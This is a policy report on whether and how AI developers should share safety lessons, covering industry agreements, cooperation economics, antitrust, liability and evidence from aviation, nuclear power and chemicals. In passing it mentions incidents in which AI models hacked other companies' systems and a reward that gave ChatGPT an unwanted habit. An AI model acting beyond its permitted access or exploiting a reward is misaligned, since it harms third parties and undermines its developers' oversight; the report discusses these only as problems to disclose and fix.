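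Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts ten companies among the signatories. One of them, the Japanese developer Sakana AI, is missing from the Dutch government's list. Google and Meta did not sign.

### Who is left out

The table shows the Forum's members, the companies in the two autumn agreements most relevant to frontier models, and those planning the standards authority. Only Anthropic and OpenAI take part in all four arrangements.

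| Company | Forum agreement | White House commitment | Paris declaration | Planning the standards authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral AI | No | No | Yes | No |
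| Hugging Face | No | No | Yes | No |

The Forum's exchange is the most detailed but also one of the smallest. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. xAI would be an obvious candidate, since it has signed the White House commitment but does not belong to the Forum.

Open-weight developers, who let anyone download and run their models, need warnings at least as much. They can publish a better version but cannot make people switch to it, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own servers can fix a flaw for every user at once. Open-weight developers therefore have more to gain from hearing about a flaw before release. Meta, which has released open-weight models, belongs to the Forum, but Mistral AI does not. According to 李, the standards authority's first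 round of assessments is not expected to include Meta or many other open-weight developers, though they could come under its standards later if their models are capable enough.

Chinese companies do not take part in any of the four arrangements. They can read the same papers and system cards as everyone else, but they do not receive the confidential warnings, some of which would also be useful to an attacker.

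Small firms and companies that build on other people's models depend even more on public sources. They may not read a system card even when one is published, since few of the developers Gao and colleagues interviewed described reading up on a model before using it. These companies also have knowledge that frontier developers lack. For example, a hospital software company may be the first to notice that a model misreads a certain kind of medical note. It can complain to the developer, who may then fix the problem without telling other customers what went wrong before the fix.

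The number of organisations that receive a warning makes a large difference. In the earlier example of twenty organisations, each with a 2% monthly chance of the same failure, a six-month delay in fixing the other nineteen systems led to about 2.3 further accidents. Suppose the first accident happens at one of six organisations that share warnings, and the other five fix their systems in two months while the remaining fourteen still take six. The average falls only to about 1.9:

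0.02 × (5 × 2 + 14 × 6) = 1.88

If all nineteen were as quick as those five, it would be about 0.8. But a warning sent to twenty organisations is more likely to leak than one sent to six, and companies may say less when more competitors are listening. One compromise is to send the full details to a small group first, then send everyone else a shorter warning once a fix is ready.

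## Why would competitors share safety knowledge, and what stops them?

A company that explains how it fixed a dangerous fault may save a rival months of work. It can still benefit if the rival shares knowledge in return, or if the fix prevents an accident that would have hurt both companies. Economists call a situation a collective action problem when everyone would gain from cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

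*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies this idea to AI companies. All three researchers worked at OpenAI at the time. In most industries, companies invest in safety because customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. These pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm falls on people who did not buy it, and regulators struggle to keep up with the technology.

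Competition weakens them further. If the company that launches first earns the most, every month of testing puts those earnings at risk. A company that cuts its testing gets ahead, and its rivals have to cut theirs to catch up. They end up roughly where they started relative to each other but with more dangerous products, even though they would have preferred to keep testing.

This race to the bottom isn't inevitable. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think they mostly avoid such a race because regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe drugs expensive to sell. The argument that companies will race depends on two assumptions. One is that being first is a real advantage, though latecomers can often learn from the leader's mistakes. The other is that companies care only about profit, which Askell and colleagues call a worst case and do not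 believe.

In 2019 it was an open question whether AI companies had this problem. They have since behaved much as the theory predicts. A 2023 open letter, signed by tens of thousands of people, asked them to stop training their most powerful models for six months. No company did, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) says this was because none could be confident that the others would, though some may simply have disagreed with the letter. But by July 2026, leading developers increasingly agreed that a slowdown might be necessary and that no company could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

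### What makes cooperation likelier

In the 2019 argument, a company cooperates if it keeps spending an acceptable amount on safety, even while competing hard on everything else. Five factors make such cooperation more likely. The examples come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers.

- High trust: each company expects the others to cooperate too. Publishing how much it spends on safety can help to convince them.
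- Shared upside: companies gain a lot when they all cooperate. Staff who work on fraud and risk at different firms already meet to compare notes for this reason.
- Low exposure: a company loses little if it cooperates and a rival does not. When the EU restricted lead in electronics, manufacturers that switched to lead-free solder had little to fear from those that didn't, because the others could not sell there.
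- Low advantage: a company gains little by breaking ranks. A manufacturer that ignores the USB standard ends up with a plug that fits almost nothing.
- Shared downside: everyone suffers if nobody cooperates. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the US nuclear industry set up a body to evaluate plants and share the results.

Askell and colleagues derive four strategies from these factors. Companies and others can correct false beliefs about the risks and about how far rivals' interests conflict. They can collaborate on research many of them need, such as datasets for safety tests. They can let outsiders see more of how they develop AI, preferably a little at a time, so neither side loses much if the other stops. And they can reward high standards or penalise low ones; a reward might be early access to new computing hardware. Sharing safety lessons is mainly a form of joint research,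 but it also builds trust because each company sees what the others are working on.

### A worked example

Companies A and B have each had a near miss and learned how to prevent a different kind of accident. Each company would lose $3 million in staff time and competitive advantage by explaining its lesson to the other. A company that does not receive the other's lesson expects to lose $5 million from the accident that lesson would have prevented. The table shows each company's expected cost in millions of dollars, with A's first.

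| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |
| A withholds | 0, 8 | 5, 5 |

If B shares, A pays $3 million by sharing and nothing by withholding. If B withholds, A pays $8 million by sharing and $5 million by withholding. Withholding saves A $3 million whatever B does, so economists call it a dominant strategy. B is in the same position, so both withhold and pay $5 million each, although each would have paid only $3 million if both had shared.

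In a second version of this example, with the other numbers unchanged, an accident at either company also costs the other $4 million, perhaps because customers lose confidence in AI generally or because regulators tighten the rules for everyone.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3, 3 | 8, 4 |
| A withholds | 4, 8 | 9, 9 |

A now pays $3 million instead of $4 million if B shares, and $8 million instead of $9 million if B withholds, so it is always better off sharing. The same is true of B, so sharing is stable. A company is better off sharing if its rival's accident would cost it more than the $3 million it spends explaining the lesson.

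Trust makes no difference in either table, because A's best choice never depends on what B does. It matters if a rival's accident does less damage to a company that has already had its own. Suppose such a company loses only another $1 million from its rival's accident, because its reputation has already suffered. If both withhold, each then pays $6 million instead of $9 million. A still does better by sharing if B shares (paying $3 million rather than $4 million), but does worse by sharing if B withholds ($8 million rather than $6 million). A should therefore share only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do so, and two companies that would both like to share might withhold because they don't trust each other to share.

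Repeated exchanges can also make sharing stable, even with the costs in the first table. Suppose the companies regularly exchange new lessons, and each stops for good once the other withholds. A company that withholds saves $3 million once, then pays an extra $2 million in every later round. Sharing is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above 60%. But this works only if a company can tell when its rival is withholding, and it may never learn of a lesson the rival keeps to itself. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round.

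The real costs are unknown and probably differ between markets. A company that sells hospital software might win customers when a competitor's product fails, so it would have even more reason to withhold safety knowledge than in the first table. The situation of frontier developers seems closer to the second table, because the incidents in which models hacked other companies' systems caused alarm about the whole industry.

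### Trade secrets

A full explanation of why a model misbehaved may reveal how the company trained it. Askell and colleagues note that research results, data and code can be hard to separate from product plans and internal systems.

A company can usually give a useful warning without revealing its secrets. OpenAI explained the reward behind ChatGPT's goblin habit without publishing its code, and other developers can check their own rewards for similar effects. If the warning depends on a secret, the company can share it under a confidentiality agreement, which preserves the legal protection that publication would end. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also promise to use the information they receive only for safety and security.

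Promises not to use a rival's ideas are hard to enforce, because an engineer cannot forget those ideas when starting on the next product. Leaving out the details means sharing less expertise.

### Antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach known as the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, whatever their justification. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually fall into this category.

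Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, shows that the legal risk depends on what companies agree to do. He considers a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies the others, which then pause similar work. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. If they sign a contract to pause, a court could treat it as a limit on output and condemn it *per se*. Using an independent auditor to trigger the pauses would be easier to defend, and a pause required by law would be legal.

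Telling other developers about a failed test is much safer than agreeing to stop work because of it. Sharing the result becomes riskier if engineers also discuss prices, launch dates or other commercially sensitive plans.

Companies cannot count on safety as a defence against antitrust claims. In a case that Felstead describes, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic, but a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states, which can deter the company from cooperating even when it is legal.

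US authorities have offered general encouragement but little specific advice. In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines accepting that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 and asked for ideas about new ones in February 2026, according to Epstein Becker & Green's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that favours free markets, urged the agencies to cover AI safety and security specifically in the new guidelines. Felstead, writing for Lawfare, suggested that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

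The EU is more explicit about joint research in general. A 2023 regulation, which Felstead quotes, states that such research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills, and that consumers can generally expect to benefit. The regulation was not written with AI safety in mind, and it exempts research agreements between competitors only if their combined market share is 25% or less when they sign, a limit the largest AI companies might exceed.

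Existing law already leaves room for sharing, which is the best reply to the antitrust worry. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can do more together than the debate about an exemption suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, and reported their views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. That guidance could be a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. If experts think ordinary law can handle a coordinated slowdown, it should also be able to handle one company warning another about a jailbreak.

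Congress has considered going further. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill from two senators, one from each party, that would exempt the sharing of threat information. That bill would remove the doubt about whether companies can legally warn each other of threats, without also allowing them to agree to slow development.

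### Liability for admitting a fault

An honest account of an accident is useful to the people suing over it. Warning others about a near miss can also create legal risk, because if the same fault later hurts someone, the warning proves that the company knew about the fault. Companies that receive the warning can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

One solution is to protect the report but not the facts in it. In US federal courts, plaintiffs generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix things. A law could treat safety reports the same way. Injured people could still obtain the company's test results and question its engineers, but they could not use the report itself to prove fault. The protection should not cover a company that reports a flaw and then leaves it in place.

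Liability also gives companies a reason to share, because a rival's warning is worth more to a company that must pay more for the accidents it causes.

### Free riding

A company can read everyone else's warnings and share none of its own. If enough companies do this, those that do share may conclude that they are using their own resources to make their competitors' products safer.

Free riding does less damage here than in many other settings, because a warning isn't used up when someone reads it. A free rider that acts on a warning also has fewer accidents, and in the second table the sender gains more from this than it loses by sharing. Contributors may also gain influence over how the industry tests its models.

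A closed group can also require members to contribute. It could ask each member to report certain kinds of failure and let an outside auditor check that member's internal records, which would also help the group tell when a rival is withholding information. Counting warnings would work poorly because members could send trivial ones.

### Safety methods that also improve capability

Some safety research makes products better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, began partly as a way to get AI systems to do what people want, and it also helped turn language models into popular chatbots. A company that develops the next such method has a commercial reason to keep it secret. Publishing the method could also speed up the race between AI developers, which it was meant to make safer.

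If a safety method also improves a product, rivals will adopt it willingly, without a regulator. That makes it one of the most effective things a company could share, if it is willing to give up the advantage. Much other safety knowledge, such as a description of how a model failed or a test that detects the failure, helps a rival avoid harm but does little to make its model more capable. Companies can share this kind of knowledge freely and think harder about whether to share training methods.

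Tests aren't always harmless to share, though. From a result showing that a model can do something dangerous, competitors also learn that the ability is within reach, and some dangerous abilities are commercially valuable. A developer could share the test and withhold the score, or give the score only to people responsible for safeguards.

### Knowledge too dangerous to publish

Some knowledge helps attackers more than defenders, at least until someone fixes the weakness it exposes. On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic published four papers about lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. One described a new attack, but a panel of cryptographers found that it did not break the US standards.

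Anthropic and OpenAI handled other findings differently, telling the US government about weaknesses that they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December 2026, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency wanted them to pause such research, but they did not announce a pause in the statement.

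These discoveries were about other people's systems rather than faults in an AI model, but a company that finds a jailbreak that works on every model has to make the same choice. Criminals can use the jailbreak the same day if the company publishes it, but other developers cannot protect themselves if it tells nobody.

The best argument against secrecy is that it seldom lasts. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If there is a 5% chance each month that somebody else finds the same weakness, the chance that somebody has found it within a year is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Secrecy is therefore useful mainly because it gives the people who maintain the vulnerable system time to repair it. They have to know enough to do so, and in cryptography most of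 them don't work for AI companies.

Companies can also release a model gradually. Askell and colleagues describe how OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019 and let a few research partners study it. This approach can reveal problems while few people are exposed to them, but it also lets the company choose who can study the model.

### Cooperation or cartel?

Critics fear that AI companies will use safety as an excuse to form a cartel, a group of companies that agree not to compete, usually so that they can charge more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together. A shared slowdown would save each company the cost of racing, but customers would wait longer for better products.

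The companies have also asked for more regulation, which makes critics more suspicious. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of requests for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought that new rules would keep challengers out while the exemption freed the leaders from competing with each other. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to makers of new drugs designing an approval process so expensive that no cheap copy ever reaches the market. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

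Other critics worry that cooperation will replace regulation, because companies can point to their meetings and promises as evidence that no law is needed. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that industries sometimes regulate themselves to forestall government regulation. They suggest that self-regulation may need the backing of an official regulator that can monitor the scheme and punish members.

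The companies answer that they are asking for government oversight, not trying to avoid it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the federal government to have the power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. The companies planned their own standards authority only after they failed to get federal oversight. OpenAI also insisted in its 2019 summary that cooperation between developers means taking precautions, not ceasing to compete. Felstead reports that Anthropic expects it would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which is hard to arrange without some kind of agreement.

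This answers the charge about regulation better than the charge about a cartel. Government tests can still favour companies that can afford them, and a slowdown can limit competition even if the motives for it are sincere. But the critics' case is mainly about slowdowns and entry rules. It is much weaker against sharing safety lessons, which needn't limit what anyone sells. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but even they propose a way to structure safety talks.

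Sharing can still harm competition if only the leading companies take part. Members of a closed group learn from each other about flaws that a start-up outside it discovers only through an accident, and customers may reasonably prefer the safer product. The group can reduce this advantage by admitting any company that meets published security requirements and by publishing its lessons once it is safe to do so. A government observer at its meetings would make it harder for members to start discussing prices and launch dates.

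### What to publish and what to withhold

The choice depends on who needs the knowledge to prevent an accident and what others could do with it.

| Who should receive it | Kinds of knowledge | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Known failures and how to test for them; causes of accidents, once fixed; methods for assessing risks and responding to incidents | Most organisations that need it belong to no closed group, and attackers gain little |
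| A closed group | Working jailbreaks; flaws that nobody has fixed; unpublished test questions; signs of an attack; early evidence of dangerous abilities | Recipients can protect or check their own systems, but publication would help attackers or spoil the tests |
| No other company | Customers' private data; passwords; prices and launch plans; working instructions for weapons | Other developers don't need it to prevent accidents, and sharing it could cause harm or break the law |

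A company can usually share a lesson from something it must keep to itself. For example, a developer whose model gives usable instructions for making a weapon can tell others which safeguard failed and how it discovered the failure, without repeating the instructions.

The right closed group also depends on the finding. Other AI developers need to hear about a jailbreak that works on their models. A weakness in widely used cryptography should go first to the people who can replace that cryptography, and a rival AI company may not need the details.

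Deciding how widely to share a safety method is hardest when the method also makes models more capable. Publication makes sense when a method prevents serious accidents and adds little capability. If it adds a lot, a company could first share it with a closed group, though that gives the group's members a commercial advantage as well as a safer product.

Most restricted knowledge should become public eventually. A jailbreak is dangerous while it works, but once developers have blocked it, a description can help a small company test its own product. When a closed group first circulates a warning, it could set a publication date and require any member that wants a delay to explain why.

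## Has sharing safety knowledge reduced accidents in other industries?

Airlines, nuclear operators and chemical companies have shared safety knowledge with their competitors for decades. In each industry, a disaster persuaded companies or their regulator that keeping lessons private was dangerous. All three also adopted better equipment and faced stricter rules over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from sharing.

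### Aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the area where that height was safe, according to *Boeing 727-231*, by the US Federal Aviation Administration. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing on the same approach, according to NASA ASRS. The pilots reported the incident anonymously, which United had recently begun to allow. They had misunderstood their clearance in the same way as the TWA crew, and their report led to a cautionary notice, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. But airlines had no common system for exchanging such notices, so the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

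The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and asked NASA to run it. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers who notice a problem can send NASA a confidential report. Analysts remove identifying details, look for hazards and alert people who can fix them. One batch of alerts covered confusing taxiway signs at a Louisiana airport and a fault in the autopilot of a Boeing 747. NASA cannot punish anyone, and the FAA, with some exceptions, cannot use the reports to penalise people. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, write that ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source had.

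Reports are only useful if somebody decides which problems to fix first. In 1997 the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which aimed to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% within ten years, according to *CAST Safety Enhancements*. Slides from CAST describe one set of teams that analysed accident data, another that developed fixes, and a third group that combined the fixes into a single plan and measured whether they worked. Airlines adopted the fixes voluntarily, though FAA inspectors could watch an airline more closely if it had not considered a risk CAST had identified.

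The team later gained access to a much larger pool of data. By 2018, the operators of 99% of US commercial flights were contributing to it, according to FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). The pooled data revealed that a device that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground sometimes sounded when there was no danger. Pilots were learning to ignore it. Analysts worked out what was setting it off, the team introduced two changes, and pilots reported fewer false alarms.

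The fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, or about 16% a year on average. The FAA gives some of the credit to new aircraft and new regulations. Nearly every airline took part, so there is no similar group of non-participating airlines for comparison. Fatal crashes are also so rare that a single crash can change the figure a lot. The drop in false alarms is better evidence that sharing helped, because analysts can trace each step from the pooled data to the fix. However, fewer false alarms do not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

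Even airlines learn less from near misses than they could. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied when airlines improve. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines made changes after their own and other airlines' accidents, but responded to near misses only when the danger was obvious.

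This weakness can have serious consequences. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators later counted more than 15,000 incidents involving helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport since 2021. Lawmakers from both parties asked why the FAA had not acted on years of close calls, as Air Freight News reports. The FAA has since announced that a single organisation will take over safety management from five parts of the agency.

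### Nuclear power

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, also followed a near miss elsewhere. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they realised their mistake in time. An engineer at the reactor's supplier urged the company to warn its other customers, but it did not. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same supplier. The operators there made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

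US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. It circulates reports on what has gone wrong at each plant and sends teams to visit plants, usually about every two years. Each team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. The team watches crews at work in the control room and on maintenance jobs, compares what it sees with the best practice its members know, and reports privately to the plant's managers.

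These visits are a good way to pass on tacit knowledge. For example, an experienced visitor can notice that a crew has begun to treat an alarm as routine, even though the written procedure requires a response. The visitor can then explain how another plant dealt with the same habit. Visitors also take ideas back to their own plants.

After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, operators from around the world extended this approach across borders by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. Soviet and Western operators both joined, and members review each other's plants and exchange incident reports.

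Nuclear companies take INPO's findings seriously partly because the heads of the companies learn how their plants compare with others, and partly because the industry's insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also close a plant. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), note that INPO had twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant. The regulator then did its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

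King and Lenox cite a detailed study by Joseph Rees, which concluded that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Rees called the nuclear regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He also noted that few companies were involved and that government regulation limited competition between them. They therefore had less reason than AI companies to keep lessons from each other.

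INPO's contribution is difficult to measure. Every US nuclear operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and meltdowns are too rare to show a trend. WANO's record shows the limits of peer review when nobody enforces it. The owner of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant was a member. Its staff estimated in 2008 that a tsunami could be far higher than the plant was designed to withstand, but the company had not raised its defences when one struck in 2011.

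### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices for tasks such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies. The association also held workshops where companies could learn from each other.

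The codes specified what companies should do but not what results they should achieve. Members assessed their own progress, and by 2000 the association had not expelled any for falling short. One of its board members described this approach as gentle, with no tough enforcement behind it.

To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They used official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, and gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. Because large plants emit more than small ones, they measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below the amount expected for its size and type of product.

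Members polluted more than non-members at the start and improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. It is therefore safer to conclude that membership did not help than that it did harm. Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, so a trade association that looked only at its own members could easily have credited the programme with a general improvement. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, also found no sign that the programme cut pollution.

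The results for accidents are more encouraging. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 a year for every 100 plants.

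The two estimates differ because companies choose whether to join, and those that join may already be more or less careful than the rest. For the larger estimate, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the fact that pressure from pollution regulators made companies more likely to join. They assumed that this pressure did not affect accidents in any other way. This may be wrong, since a company that expects more inspections might also maintain its equipment better. Matching avoids this assumption but cannot account for differences that the researchers did not measure. Both methods suggest a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

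King and Lenox suspected that the programme needed outsiders who could check on members and penalise them. The industry replied in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it also required members to get certification from an outside body. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Outside checks may therefore achieve little by themselves. A certifier can withhold a certificate, but that is a much milder threat than closing a nuclear plant.

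The programme may also have weakened one reason for sharing. In the earlier example of two AI companies, each benefited from sharing because it suffered when the other had an accident. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company also hurt others, but hurt them less after Responsible Care began. When a programme reassures the public in this way, careful companies suffer less from the mistakes of careless ones, so they have less reason to help those companies improve.

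### Learning from other people's failures

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University used accident records to estimate how much US coal mines learn from each other. His paper, *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, uses data from 1983 to 2006 that included 938 fatal incidents. After a fatal accident, the risk of another at the same mine fell by about 85% for two years, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster*. The risk at other US mines fell by only 2.5% to 3%.

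The small effect could still prevent more deaths because it applies to so many mines, so even a weak lesson is worth circulating widely. If there were 1,000 other mines, all with the same initial risk, a 2.5% reduction at each would prevent about 29 times as many accidents as an 85% reduction at one mine (1,000 × 0.025 ÷ 0.85).

Five years after a fatal accident, a mine was again as dangerous as it had been before the accident. Madsen suggested that this was partly because 37% of the industry's workers left their jobs each year, so fewer people remembered the accident. The accident's effect on safety at other mines grew stronger after three or four years, probably because regulators had by then tightened the rules, which stay in force after the people who remember the accident have left.

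Madsen and Vinit Desai then studied more than 4,600 space launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail again. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, after a year they had kept an estimated 89% of what they learned from failures, compared with 34% of what they learned from successes. These results concern an organisation's own failures, so they do not show that a warning from a rival would have had the same effect.

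The US space shuttle programme illustrates how differently an organisation can respond to a near miss and a failure. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during a launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster rocket. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. Foam broke off again when Columbia launched in January 2003, and this time the shuttle was destroyed and its seven crew members died. A major investigation followed and recommended 29 changes. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports Desai's view that NASA responded differently because it had counted the Atlantis flight as a success.

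However, the usual way of measuring such learning has a serious flaw, according to *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*. Researchers typically test whether the chance of failure depends on how many successes and failures an organisation has already had. But the count of past failures goes up only after a failure, so each period with the same count is a run of successes that ends in a failure. In the statistical model, this pattern can look like a risk that grows with each success and drops after each failure. In simulated data with random outcomes and no learning, the method usually produced strong evidence of learning.

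The critique cites the launch study and earlier studies of railways and airlines as examples of this approach. It makes their conclusions much less certain, though it does not prove them wrong. A study of liver transplants that used a better method found no direct evidence that surgical teams learned from failure. The flaw comes from an organisation's own record, so it matters less for estimates of learning from others. Those estimates have a different problem, because the total number of accidents elsewhere keeps rising over the same years in which technology improves.

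Two other studies suggest that outside bodies play a large part in how companies learn from accidents. Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, found that US freight railways learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own between 1975 and 2001, mainly through the recommendations of independent investigators and through new regulations. *No Firm Is an Island*, a study of large airlines around the world from 1981 to 2011, found that the strength of outside monitoring influenced how quickly airlines learned from failures. A company that only hears about a rival's accident may decide that the same thing could never happen to it, but an investigator's recommendation makes that harder to believe.

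### Which design choices matter

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. They did not calculate how many accidents each system prevented, so the comparison is more useful for understanding why people report problems and what happens to the reports.

Who should receive reports depends on what the reports are for. People are more candid with an organisation that cannot punish them, but such an organisation cannot hold a company responsible for harm. Few reporting systems achieve both candour and accountability, so an industry may need two. Airlines, for example, must notify the FAA of certain accidents, while their staff can report less serious problems to NASA in confidence.

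Compulsory reporting can prevent harm as well as record it. Wei and Heim cite a study in which complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% after states required companies to report data breaches to the authorities, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also stolen the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

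People who might get into trouble for reporting an incident care about being protected. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if nobody could use the reports in court. Confidentiality also has a drawback, because an analyst who has removed every identifying detail cannot go back to ask what happened. People learn little from vague reports of near misses.

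Near misses make up most of the available evidence. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A system that accepted only the most serious cases would have missed more than 99% of these incidents. But a low threshold for reporting can overwhelm analysts with complaints that have little to do with safety, so somebody has to decide which reports matter.

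Following up on reports may be the hardest part to get right. NASA also runs a confidential system for US railways, modelled on ASRS, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. An independent recipient and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to attract most companies or keep all those that joined. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA had involved the industry early in designing ASRS, and people who reported a problem could see the alerts and changes that resulted.

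### How well the lessons transfer to AI

Airlines can use each other's lessons because they fly the same types of aircraft to the same airports under similar procedures. United's warning about the approach to Dulles would have been just as useful to TWA, but a warning about one company's AI model may not apply to another's. The aviation team could also check whether its changes had reduced false alarms, because airlines kept using the same warning device. By contrast, an AI developer may replace a model before anyone knows whether a fix has worked.

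The comparison with aviation works better when many companies build products on the same model, because a flaw in the model affects all of them, much as a faulty part affects every airline that flies the same aircraft. It also works for lessons that do not depend on the model, such as how to avoid data leakage or who should be able to stop a launch.

Harm from AI is often much harder to see than a plane crash. Each person affected by Arkansas's faulty home-care algorithm saw what looked like an ordinary administrative decision. People can't report harm they don't notice, so someone has to look for it by comparing results across thousands of cases, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis model. Wei and Heim add that most safety reporting systems were not designed for violations of people's rights, such as discrimination.

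It is also harder to tell whether sharing works in AI, because there is no equivalent of the FAA's figure for deaths per 100 million passengers. AI does have one advantage over aviation, because a developer that has kept the right records can run the same model on the same input hundreds of times, whereas investigators cannot repeat a crash.

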